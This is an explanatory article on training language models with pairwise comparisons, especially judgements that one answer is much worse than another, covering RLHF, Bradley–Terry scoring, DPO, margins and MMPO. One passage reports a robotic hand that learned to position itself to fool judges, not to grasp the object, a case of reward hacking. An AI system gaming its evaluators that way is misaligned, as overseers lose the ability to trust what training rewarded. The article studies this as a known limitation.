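# Training AI models with the question "is this answer much worse than that one?"

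## What does it mean to train a model by asking whether one answer is much worse than another?

Comparison-based training methods adjust how an AI model behaves. A judge, who may be a person or another model, compares two answers to the same question, and training then makes answers like the favoured one more likely. In one variant, the judge decides only whether either answer is much worse than the other. Nobody has to supply a correct answer. This variant has no founding paper, and no published study appears to have trained a language model on that question alone. The evidence comes from similar methods, mainly those using graded comparisons, pairs of wrong answers, or expert ratings that researchers have turned into rankings.

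### How training changes a model's answers

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Two runs on the same question can therefore produce different answers. Researchers call a model a policy when they treat it as a source of answers, each with some probability of appearing. Training the policy changes those probabilities.

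In supervised fine-tuning, someone supplies an answer as correct or good, and training raises the probability of its tokens until the model tends to write that way. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, contrasts this with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's rankings of answers the model itself wrote.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. First, judges evaluate answers from the policy, the model being trained, often by choosing between two. Developers then use these judgments to train a reward model, which learns to predict what the judges would prefer and can score any answer. This training usually uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which links scores to choices. In the last step, the policy writes new answers, the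 reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs of answers that were compared.

### Three questions for a judge

Suppose someone asks a model why the Roman Republic fell. Answer A is that armies had become loyal to their generals. Answer B is that constitutional custom, the unwritten rules that had held ambitious men in check, had broken down. Answer C is that Carthage conquered Rome in 44 BC. Historians cannot settle whether A or B is better, but C is false, because Rome had destroyed Carthage in 146 BC.

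A judge who sees these answers two at a time might have to say which is better, how much better it is, or whether one is much worse.

| Pair | Which is better? | How much better? | Is one much worse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A or B, depending on the historian | Slightly, or about the same | No; the pair stays unranked |
| A and C | A | A is much better | Yes, C |
| B and C | B | B is much better | Yes, C |

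Asking only which answer is better yields a pairwise comparison, which records only the winner. A historian who slightly prefers A produces the same kind of record as one who firmly rejects C. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the format is simple, but its weakness is that it "may hide intensity of preference".

A graded comparison records how much better one answer is than the other. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on post-training shows a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale from the early work on Anthropic's Claude that has no tie, so the judge must favor one answer. Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces these grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which removes the distinction between a slight preference and a strong one.

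The last column of the table shows a much-worse flag. The judge raises it only when one answer is clearly and greatly worse, and otherwise leaves the pair unranked. A judge can flag C without taking sides between the generals and the constitution. But flags lose information. If A is slightly better argued than B, a flag can't record that. Two careful judges may also draw the line at "much" in different places. Anyone can turn graded comparisons into flags by keeping the two ends of the scale and dropping the middle, so studies of graded comparisons are the nearest evidence on how flags would behave.

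A flag on C means only that A is much better than an answer in which Carthage wins. Many mistaken accounts of the Republic would pass the same test, so the flag doesn't show that A is correct.

### Hard-to-label targets

Comparisons are most attractive where labels are hardest to get. A hard-to-label target is a quality people want in answers when nobody can reliably write down the correct answer. The difficulty has at least three sources, which need different remedies.

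Sometimes a question has a right answer that is hard to find, and more time and money help. A long computer program either contains a security hole or doesn't, and a skilled reviewer could probably find out given enough days. Casper and colleagues point out that such effort is often not feasible even when all the information is available in principle, and they cite a 2022 study in which people overlooked security holes that coding assistants had introduced.

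The Roman question is hard because experts disagree. Asking a thousand more historians would measure the split more exactly, but it would not make A or B the correct label. Much of what people ask a chatbot is like this. For example, Lambert shows his students two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each written by a different model, and asks which is better. He says developers use preferences when there is no right answer.

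On some questions, judges make systematic errors, meaning that they are wrong in the same direction every time. Collecting more judgements then makes the wrong verdict look firmer. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object. The judges saw only flat images of a three-dimensional scene, and the hand learned to place itself in their line of sight instead of moving towards the object. Every judge had the same view, so additional judges would have approved of it too. Judges would likewise miss the error in answer C if they had all learned from the same faulty schoolbook that Carthage outlived the Republic.

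There is no sharp line between targets that are expensive to label correctly and targets that judges get wrong. In another 2022 experiment that Casper and colleagues cite, people checking a model's summaries missed over half of the critical errors even with unlimited time. A developer who believes that a target is only expensive to label may have judges who would label it wrong however much the developer spent.

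### From handwriting samples to language models

Building a measure out of comparisons is much older than AI. In 1927 the Chicago psychologist Louis Thurstone explained, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, how to place handwriting specimens or children's drawings on a scale of excellence when a judge says only which of two is better. He started from the fact that judges are inconsistent, and the same person may reverse the verdict on the same pair another day. Thurstone used the rate of reversal to measure how far apart two specimens are on the scale. The more evenly the verdicts divide, the closer together the specimens are.

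In the simplest version of the law, the judge's impression of every specimen wavers by the same amount, and that amount is the unit of the scale. The distance between two specimens is then

S₁ − S₂ = 1.41 × x₁₂

where x₁₂ is the number of standard deviations on a normal curve that matches the share of verdicts for the first specimen. Suppose that 55 verdicts in 100 put answer A above B and 99 in 100 put A above C. A then stands about 0.18 units above B and about 3.3 units above C. The gulf emerges from plain better-or-worse verdicts, given enough of them, and no judge ever has to use the word "much".

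The larger distance is also less certain. If two of the hundred verdicts had been reversed, the gap between A and C would drop from 3.3 to about 2.7, while the gap between A and B would change by only 0.07. Thurstone therefore weighted pairs according to how their verdicts divided. When the verdicts are nearly unanimous, it is almost certain which answer is better but unclear exactly how much better, and a much-worse flag is meant to record only which one is better.

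Thurstone derived his law for one judge comparing the same things many times, and was more cautious about applying it to groups. He thought it was safe to pool many people's verdicts unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices" for or against particular features of a specimen. Historians from rival schools are split in that way, so averaging their verdicts would give A and B positions on a scale that may not match any single historian's view. *Comparative Separation* (Xi, Capak and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing software for fairness, cites Thurstone as having established that people are more consistent when they compare than when they rate. But his 1927 paper is about how to construct a scale, so the claim about consistency needs separate evidence.

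Ninety years later, comparisons became a practical way to train neural networks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game-playing program. People could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and trained the program to maximise the reward it predicted. On simulated robotics tasks, programs trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as programs trained on the true score. Atari games were harder, but the programs still learned a good deal on most of them. The researchers also used the method to teach behaviour that had no score, such as a backflip.

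Two details of that design matter for much-worse flags. A tie was recorded as half a vote for each clip, but a pair that the judge could not compare was left out of the data. A pair left unranked under the flag is like the second case, because the model is not told that A and B are equally good. The researchers also assumed that one response in ten was random. They reasoned that people make mistakes at some constant rate however far apart the two clips are, so judges will sometimes get even a glaring difference wrong.

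Researchers then applied the method to text. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a 2020 project that used people's preferences between summaries to train a model to summarise, and OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, whose answers people preferred to those of much larger models without such training. In 2023 Casper and colleagues called RLHF the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models, naming GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2-Chat.

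### Comparisons in training in 2026

Comparisons are no longer central to the training recipes that developers publish. In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book, Verma (2026) describes three kinds of training that follow once a model has learned to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards teaches judgement by checking answers with a program, such as a unit test or an exact match with a known result. Verifiable rewards suit mathematics and coding, but not questions such as why the Republic fell.

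NVIDIA's open Nemotron models combine checked rewards with a reward model trained on human preferences. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes checked rewards as the primary stage of reinforcement learning, covering 21 kinds of task at once. NVIDIA also uses the reward model during that stage, then adds a separate RLHF stage at the end to improve instruction-following and the general quality of interaction. For the successor models in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the company ran both kinds of training together and sent each answer either to a program that checks it or to a reward model. Some developers use no comparisons in reinforcement learning. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a program could check the answers to all the team's prompts, so the team avoided the noise of a reward model.

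The judge in these pipelines is usually a model that has learned from people's comparisons. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained one on comparisons graded from 1 to 6, where 1 means that the first response is far superior and 6 that the second is. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA arranges the answers in a circle and compares each with the next, which takes 16. The judge gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and also grades the pair. Although the judge learns from graded comparisons, its own grade enters the policy's reward only to break ties between equal helpfulness scores. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares every pair of answers instead of using the circle.

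The human feedback in RLHF can be quite indirect. *Rufus-Air* (2026) ran its RLHF stage against a reward model that others had released, and collected no new human labels for it. It is hard to tell how far this holds at the largest closed companies, because the collection of preference data is, according to Lambert, the most opaque part of the modern pipeline.

When no program can check an answer, rubrics are now an alternative to comparisons. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria that a judge model applies one by one and combines into a score. *JudgmentBench* (2026) names rubrics and preferences as the two dominant forms of supervision in such domains, and cites work in which rubric-trained models did better at following instructions. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that rubrics depend strongly on the quality of the judge that applies them. The Chinese developer DeepSeek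 has gone furthest in adopting rubrics. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its engineers report replacing conventional reward models with rubrics for hard-to-verify tasks and training the model itself to act as the judge, which they say takes only a small set of human annotations.

A rubric for the Roman question could take marks off for wrong dates, which would penalize answer C. But someone would also have to decide beforehand whether an answer should lose marks for never mentioning the armies, and the historians still disagree about that. A judge comparing A with C can reject C without settling that disagreement.

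## How does a judgement between two answers change the model?

A historian compares answer A, about armies loyal to their generals, with answer C, about the Carthaginian conquest, and prefers A. The developer stores the question, the better answer and the worse one. Software then uses that record to make small changes to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how likely each token is. Most methods give each answer a score, use a formula to convert the difference between two scores into a predicted verdict, and adjust whatever produces the scores so that the predictions fit the actual verdicts better.

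### From a verdict to a score

The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(C) are the scores of the two answers, then

P(A preferred to C) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(C))) = σ(r(A) − r(C))

where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1.0 gives 0.731 and a lead of 3.0 gives 0.953. Thurstone's law does the same job with a normal curve. Bradley–Terry scores have a different unit, so a pair on which 55 verdicts in 100 favour one answer corresponds to a lead of 0.20, and a pair with 99 in 100 to a lead of 4.6.

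The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to the Roman question would not change any prediction, so comparisons cannot establish a zero point, and a high score does not mean that an answer is good. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) treats two sets of scores that differ in this way as equivalent and notes that they lead to the same trained model.

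Training needs a measure of how badly the scores fit a verdict. That measure, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to what the judge actually chose:

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(C))

If A's score is already 1.0 above C's, the predicted preference is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. Training then raises A's score and lowers C's in proportion to the slope of the loss, which is 1 − 0.731 = 0.269. If the scores contradicted the record, with C ahead by 1.0, the slope would be 0.731. With A ahead by 5.0, it would be only 0.007. Records that the scores already fit well therefore change the scores little, although their effect never quite reaches zero.

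Thurstone imagined many verdicts on the same pair, but a reward model usually gets only one. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, contrast this with the public arenas in which people compare chatbots. One arena had 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model was compared over 26,000 times on average. In reward modelling, a typical answer is compared only once, which is too little to estimate a separate score for every answer. A reward model therefore computes the score from features of the text. A verdict against C then also lowers the scores of other answers that resemble C, including answers to questions no judge has seen. This is useful when the answers resemble C in their false history, but harmful when they resemble it in something incidental, such as length.

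### Two routes from scores to new answers

The older method is to train a separate reward model and then use reinforcement learning. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's engineers copied the chat model and replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. They used a copy so that the reward model would have the same knowledge as the model whose answers it would score. Without that knowledge, it might favour false claims that were confidently stated. Meta trained its reward models on more than 1.4 million comparisons it had collected, plus public data.

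Reinforcement learning then looks for a policy that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

average score of the policy's answers − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that movement. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. Because text consists of separate tokens, the software cannot follow the slope of the score back through it and has to train the policy on scored samples instead. The standard algorithm for this is proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

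Meta's engineers also used a simpler procedure. The policy generated several answers to each prompt, and the engineers fine-tuned the policy on the answer the reward model scored highest. They used only this procedure for the first four rounds of *Llama 2* training and added PPO afterwards.

For the penalised objective there is an exact solution, and it shows what the scores do to the policy:

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

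Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of writing answer y, π\*(y) is its probability under the best possible policy, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. If A scores one point more than C and β is 0.5, the odds of A against C rise by a factor of 7.4. If β is 0.1, they rise by a factor of about 22,000, so a small difference in score can cause a very large difference in behaviour.

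Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the newer route, runs this solution backwards. Rafailov and colleagues observed that any policy is the best policy for some set of scores, and that rearranging the equation recovers them:

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z

Nobody can compute Z in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a question, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

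DPO loss = −log σ( β log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − β log(π(C) / π₀(C)) )

An answer's score now depends on how much more likely the policy has become to write it. At the start of training the policy has not changed, so both scores are zero and the formula predicts a preference of 0.5. Suppose β is 0.5 and, some steps later, A has become twice as likely and C half as likely. The difference in scores is then 0.693, the predicted preference is 0.667, and the push on the scores has fallen from 0.5 to 0.333. Rafailov and colleagues found that this shrinking push was important, because the model could degenerate when they tried a naive version that pushed equally hard on every pair. However, the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so it can fall even while both answers become less likely.

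*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that including π₀ in this loss penalizes the policy for drifting from π₀. In its basic form, the method trains the policy on a fixed collection of answer pairs, usually written by the starting model, without generating new answers. If the policy later starts producing a new kind of bad answer, the collection contains no judgement of it.

### Making a large difference count for more

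Nothing in either route so far distinguishes a narrow preference from the rejection of an absurd answer. Meta's annotators did record the distinction. They marked each chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). The engineers then changed the reward model's loss to

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(C) − m)

where m is a margin that depends on the grade. If A leads C by 1.0 and the margin is also 1.0, the loss behaves as if the two answers were level. It rises from 0.313 to 0.693, and the push rises from 0.269 to 0.5. A lead that would have been adequate for an ordinary preference is too small for a strong one.

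*Llama 2* tested two sets of margins on the helpfulness reward model. The small margins ranged from 1 for "significantly better" down to 0 for "negligibly better", and the large ones from 3 down to 0. The percentages below show how often each version of the reward model agreed with the annotators.

| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
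|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

The large margins add only 1.6 points of accuracy on the pairs that matter most for a much-worse flag, and lose a little on the pairs that a flag would leave unranked. Accuracy depends far more on the pair's grade than on the margin. Even without a margin, the reward model was right about four times in five on the clearest pairs and barely more than half the time on the closest. Meta's engineers also noticed that margins, especially large ones, pushed scores towards two extremes, with few answers in between. They warned that PPO can be sensitive to such a change in the distribution of scores.

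The same idea works without a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) subtracts a margin, called an offset, inside the DPO loss. The offset is the logarithm of the difference in quality between the two answers. On a seven-point scale, a difference of one point gives an offset of zero, which is ordinary DPO, and a difference of six gives 1.79. The logarithm keeps very large differences from dominating. In a test on film reviews, the model reached a given level of positive sentiment with less drift from the starting model when the offset was the logarithm than when it was the raw difference.

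The offset had the clearest benefit when data were scarce. The researchers trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters to write less toxic text, using a classifier to score the answers. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, ordinary DPO hardly reduced toxicity, while the version with an offset cut it almost by half. With 10,000 pairs, the two methods' results were closer. The evidence from human grades is weaker. When the models were trained on summaries of Reddit posts that people had rated from 1 to 7, GPT-4 preferred the offset model's summaries to those of ordinary DPO in 51, 50, 62, 48 and 57 per cent of cases at five settings of randomness. There were only 100 test prompts, so most of those figures are compatible with no difference.

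A margin can also determine which pairs training skips. *Some things are more Cringe than others* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a gate that closes once the model gives the better answer a much higher probability than the worse one, so that training can concentrate on pairs the model still confuses. This margin comes from the model's own probabilities, and the judge doesn't say how much better one answer is. On a benchmark for following instructions, the gated method beat an older OpenAI model in 54.7 per cent of comparisons, against 50.2 per cent for DPO. Part of that lead came from a second round of training on newly written answers, since DPO reached 53.6 per cent when it had a second round too. A gate that closed abruptly at a fixed gap reached only 49.9 per cent, less than one that closed gradually, which is weak evidence against sharp cut-offs in training.

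### Training towards a gap of the right size

The loss with a margin always falls a little more as A's lead over C grows, however large that lead already is. *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the label. Recording that A beat C sets the target probability of preferring A to exactly 1, which the Bradley–Terry formula reaches only when the difference in scores is infinite. A model can keep moving towards that target by memorising its training pairs.

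Their method, MMPO, replaces the 1 with a probability that depends on the gap in quality:

p = σ(γ × m)

Here m is the gap and γ is a setting that determines how quickly a gap turns into confidence. In one of their examples, a judge rates two acrostic poems 10 and 1, and the target probability is 0.95. When the ratings are 10 and 7, it is 0.7. The loss has two terms, one for each possible verdict:

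loss = −p × log σ(d) − (1 − p) × log σ(−d)

where d is the current difference in scores. The push becomes p − σ(d), so it is zero when d equals γ × m and turns negative beyond that point. The next table shows the push under each method. A positive number drives the two scores apart, and a negative one draws them together.

| Current lead of the better answer | Plain label | Margin of 1.0 | MMPO, target 0.95 | MMPO, target 0.7 |
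|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.450 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.500 | 0.219 | −0.031 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.119 | −0.003 | −0.253 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.018 | −0.043 | −0.293 |

MMPO keeps pushing the two scores apart until the lead is almost 3 if one poem is much better, but starts to pull them back together before the lead reaches 1 if it is only slightly better. MMPO works mainly by making weak preferences count for less, whereas a margin makes strong ones count for more.

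Kim and colleagues tested the method on Google's Gemma with 2 and 7 billion parameters and on Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion. They used two preference datasets. UltraFeedback has about 61,000 training pairs whose answers GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset comes from Reddit, and the gap between two answers is the difference in their net votes. They drew 55,000 pairs from this dataset, spread evenly over small and large gaps. They measured the results on MT-bench, a set of conversations in which GPT-4 grades each reply out of 10.

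| Model and preference data | Before preference training | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, GPT-4 ratings | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B, GPT-4 ratings | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B, Reddit votes | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, Reddit votes | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

In the Reddit rows, ordinary DPO made the 7B model worse than before, and MMPO made it better. Two comments with 142 and 140 votes are probably about equally good, but DPO treats the first as clearly better. The model trained with DPO was 96 per cent confident that the first was better, compared with 69 per cent for the model trained with MMPO. On a range of human preference data, the average mismatch between the 7B model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.198 with DPO to 0.097 with MMPO.

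Matching the softening to the size of each gap matters. When Kim and colleagues instead lowered every target by the same constant, the 7B model's score on the GPT-4 data fell to 7.12, below its score with ordinary DPO.

MMPO models also distinguished good answers from bad more accurately on RewardBench, a collection of test pairs. The 7B model's average accuracy rose from 73.0 to 75.6 per cent, but its accuracy on the safety pairs fell from 73.7 to 71.1. Another test used reward models to pick the best of several answers. With ordinary training, the 2B reward model's picks improved up to 64 candidates but were slightly worse at 256, a mild case of over-optimisation. With MMPO, the picks kept improving up to 256 candidates. They were worse than those from ordinary training at 16 and 64 candidates, but better at 256.

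The researchers reported whichever checkpoint scored highest on MT-bench, so they used the same benchmark to select the models and to evaluate them. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 produced both the training ratings and the final scores, so a model that learned GPT-4's particular preferences would score higher even if its answers were no better. The results are also limited to models with at most 8 billion parameters.

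Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes closer than any of these to a much-worse flag. They dropped every pair whose gap was below a threshold and trained the 7B model with ordinary DPO on the rest. A judge that responded only when one answer was clearly worse would produce roughly the same set of pairs, except that here the gaps came from ratings and votes.

| Training pairs, GPT-4 ratings | Share of data | MT-bench | Training pairs, Reddit votes | Share of data | MT-bench |
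|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 7.40 | All | 100% | 6.49 |
| Gap above 0 | 94% | 6.93 | Gap above 1 | 83% | 6.76 |
| Gap above 1 | 58% | 7.03 | Gap above 2 | 74% | 7.04 |
| Gap above 2 | 35% | 7.07 | Gap above 5 | 57% | 7.08 |

Discarding the close pairs improved results with the noisy votes but worsened them with the GPT-4 ratings. MMPO, which kept every pair, beat all of these versions. The left half of the table is hard to interpret, because removing the 6 per cent of pairs with tied ratings lowered the score by almost half a point, while removing many more pairs after that raised it slightly. Ties carry no information about which answer is better, so removing them should not do much harm. The drop may be due to chance in a single training run, in which case the smaller differences in the table mean little. The improvement on the votes is larger and grows steadily with the threshold,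 so it is better evidence that a coarse judgement can be more useful than a fine but unreliable one.

### Where the sizes come from

Meta asked its annotators to grade each pair. Kim and colleagues instead subtracted one answer's separate rating from the other's, which is easy when a model does the rating, but the same gap can mean different things in different datasets. In their Gemma 7B experiments, they set γ to 1.1 for GPT-4's ratings and 0.3 for Reddit votes, so a gap of two became a target of 0.90 for the former and 0.65 for the latter. Gaps in votes ranged up to 43,000, and a comment may collect votes merely because many people saw it. Where no ratings exist, Kim and colleagues suggest measuring how similar the two texts are, assuming that similar answers are usually of similar quality. They found a clear trend in that direction, with a lot of scatter. The assumption would fail for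 two proofs that differ only in one symbol that makes one of them wrong.

Judges can also indicate how large a difference is without giving a number. *Comparing Comparisons*, a workshop paper on reinforcement learning, proposes a "distinguishability query", in which a person sees two pairs of recorded behaviours, decides which pair is easier to compare, and then states a preference within that pair only. The historian would find A and C easier to compare than A and B, and that choice would imply that the distance from A to C is greater. Each query therefore yields both a preference and some information about its strength. The paper's experiments suggest that programs can learn faster from such queries. *Comparing Comparisons* also predicts that they will tire people less, since nobody has to judge the harder pair.

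How easily a judge can choose between two answers indicates how much they differ in quality when the difference is visible. A program with a hidden security hole may be far worse than one without, yet almost impossible to tell apart from it. The judge would call that pair hard, and training would treat a large difference as a slight one. A much-worse flag has the same weakness, because a judge can't flag a difference without noticing it.

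People seem to like questions that let them decline to choose. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a thesis on robots, compared a sliding scale with a choice between two behaviours that also offered "About Equal". Users found the choice slightly but consistently easier. The scale did better on quantitative measures, so the easier question gave somewhat less information.

### A judge with a threshold

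A much-worse flag has three outcomes, like the ordinary format with a tie, which *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines as a choice between worse, better and equal. But two answers can differ noticeably without either being much worse.

The simplest model of such a judge has a fixed threshold. Suppose three answers have qualities 9, 7 and 5, and the judge raises a flag when the gap is at least 3. The judge flags the 5 when it appears beside the 9, but leaves the other two pairs, 9 with 7 and 7 with 5, unranked. Mathematicians call an ordering of this kind a semiorder. "Much worse" is transitive, meaning that it carries over from one pair to the next, but "not much worse" isn't, as these three answers show. A developer who recorded unranked pairs as ties would be claiming that 9 equals 7 and 7 equals 5. Together those claims imply that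 9 equals 5, which contradicts the flag.

Real judges have no such sharp line. *DAPPER* (2025), a study of robot learning, asked people which of two behaviours was closer to a stated target. When the behaviours were very similar, people called about 60 per cent of the pairs indistinguishable. That share fell as the difference grew, eventually reaching zero. When people did choose, they were right more than 80 per cent of the time at every level of difference, and always right at the larger ones. Seeing any difference at all is a lower threshold than "much worse", but judgements of "much worse" are likely to show a similar gradual change.

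A result of Amini and colleagues gives the flag a formula of this gradual kind. They show that the Bradley–Terry model is what one gets when a judge sees each answer's score with some random error of a particular shape and picks whichever looks higher. They then ask how often the better answer will appear to lead by more than a given amount t. The probability is

P(the worse answer looks worse by more than t) = σ(d − t)

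where d is the true difference in scores. If t is the judge's threshold for "much", this is the chance of a correct flag. The chance that the judge flags the better answer by mistake is σ(−d − t), and the judge leaves the pair unranked the rest of the time. With a threshold of 3, the formulas give the following figures.

| True difference | Flags the worse answer | Flags the better answer | Leaves the pair unranked | Picks the wrong answer when forced to choose |
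|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26.9% | 0.7% | 72.4% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 73.1% | 0.1% | 26.8% | 1.8% |
| 6 | 95.3% | 0.01% | 4.7% | 0.2% |

At a difference of 2, about one flag in 40 is on the wrong answer, compared with about one error in eight forced choices, but the judge flags neither answer in nearly three quarters of those pairs. The lower error rate depends on the errors being random. If every judge has learned from the same faulty schoolbook that Carthage won, they will perceive the true answer as worse, and raising the threshold will only mean that they flag it when they think it is much worse.

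The formula for a correct flag also has the same form as the loss with a margin, so training on flagged pairs with m set to the judge's threshold fits the scores to this model of the judge. A developer could include unranked pairs too. An unranked pair is most probable when the two scores are equal, so training on it would bring them closer together. That would be reasonable if the judge had compared the answers and seen no great difference, but misleading if the judge had been unable to assess them. The developer can avoid this problem by leaving unranked pairs out.

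Suppose the starting model answers the Roman question with A 40 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 30 per cent. The judge flags C against A and again against B, and leaves A and B unranked. Let the reward model give A and B equal scores and put C three points lower. With β at 1, the exact solution for the best policy gives A 56 per cent, B 42 per cent and C 2 per cent. Training has almost eliminated C, the false answer, and kept the ratio of A to B at four to three.

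Suppose instead that historians must say which answer is better, and 60 in 100 choose A over B. The Bradley–Terry model turns that split into a lead of 0.405 for A. With β at 1, the odds of A against B rise from 4:3 to 2:1. With β at 0.1, they rise to 77:1. Amini and colleagues tried values of β from 0.05 to 0.5 in their toxicity experiment, so 0.1 is not an extreme choice. Training may stop well short of the exact solution, but it still pushes the odds towards A. The model can therefore end up favouring A over B almost every time when only a modest majority of historians did. A question about which answer is much worse would never have recorded that majority.

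This works only if the scores of A and B stay level, and flags do not guarantee that. If the judge had compared C only with A, there would be no verdict on B, and B's score would depend on what the reward model had learned from other texts. The model might give B a higher score for being longer.

Flags can also rank acceptable answers indirectly. If an answer of quality 4 is added to the earlier three, it is much worse than the 9 and the 7, but not much worse than the 5. The 7 now has a win that the 5 lacks, so training can score it higher, although the judge never ranked the two against each other. This works only while the policy still writes some answers bad enough to provide the contrast. Once all its answers lie within one threshold of each other, the judge flags nothing and this question provides no further training signal. Similarly, as the chat model in the *Llama 2* project improved,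 annotators graded a smaller share of pairs "significantly better" and a much larger share "negligibly better" or "unsure".

### When a correct ordering is enough

Flags and grades give only a rough idea of how much better one answer is than another, but Sun and colleagues argue that some uses of a reward model don't require this information. Suppose a policy writes 500 answers to a question and the reward model is used only to pick the best. Top scores of 3, 2 and 1 lead to the same choice as top scores of 30, 2 and 1. The reward model just has to place any two answers in the right order, which Sun and colleagues call order consistency, and the Bradley–Terry model is one way of achieving this.

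Other methods depend on the sizes of the scores. The solution for the penalised objective puts each score into an exponential, so changing a 3 to a 30 would put nearly all the probability on one answer. PPO also responds to the sizes of the scores, while Meta's fine-tuning on winning answers needs only their order. DPO builds the Bradley–Terry model into its loss.

Sun and colleagues tested an alternative to the Bradley–Terry model for cases where only the order of the scores matters. They labelled every answer as a winner or a loser, trained an ordinary classifier to predict the label from the answer alone, and used the classifier's confidence as the score. They compared the two methods in more than 12,000 runs, covering six versions of three small language models. An existing reward model supplied the verdicts, with simulated errors that were more common on close pairs. They measured success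 by the quality of the answer each method picked from 500. The classifiers generally did better, and their advantage grew as more verdicts were wrong, but the Bradley–Terry model did better when the error rate was below 10 per cent. If much-worse flags are as accurate as the threshold model predicts, their error rate would fall below that level, but the experiment did not test flags or train a policy.

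Flags are also not enough for order consistency, because they don't directly rank answers that are within the threshold of each other. A reward model trained on them would reliably avoid C among the 500, but its choice between A and B would be close to arbitrary.

The theory and experiments of Sun and colleagues support different choices of which pairs to show a judge. Their bound on the error in a score difference has a divisor of roughly p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the judge prefers the first answer. That divisor is 25 times smaller at p = 0.99 than at p = 0.55, so the bound is much looser for pairs that are far apart. Large distances on Thurstone's scale are also less certain, so close pairs are better for measuring exact distances.

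Pairs of answers that were far apart in quality worked well for training reward models to find good answers. Sun and colleagues had the policy write ten answers to each prompt and built one set of training pairs from the two middle-ranked answers and another from the best and the worst. Reward models trained on the middle pairs often failed to improve the choice of answers at all, while those trained on the extremes did not have this problem. Comparing answers to different prompts fixed the problem for the first group, because it brought in larger differences, but added little for the second. When the researchers drew two answers to the same prompt at random, the average gap was about as small as between the middle-ranked ones, so a judge who flagged only much worse answers would leave many such pairs unranked. To find the best and worst of ten in advance, the researchers needed a reward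 model that could already rank the answers.

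## How does this differ from training on answers labelled as true?

Suppose a historian writes answer A, about armies loyal to their generals, and a developer uses it as the correct answer in supervised fine-tuning. The loss is

loss = −log π(A)

where π(A) is the probability that the policy writes A. No other answer appears in the formula. B and C lose probability only because the total has to stay at 100 per cent. If the policy starts with A at 40 per cent and B and C at 30 per cent each, and training can adjust each answer separately, this loss pushes B and C down equally hard. It makes no difference that B is a respectable explanation and C has Carthage conquering Rome. A much-worse flag on C against A raises A's score, lowers C's and does nothing to B's.

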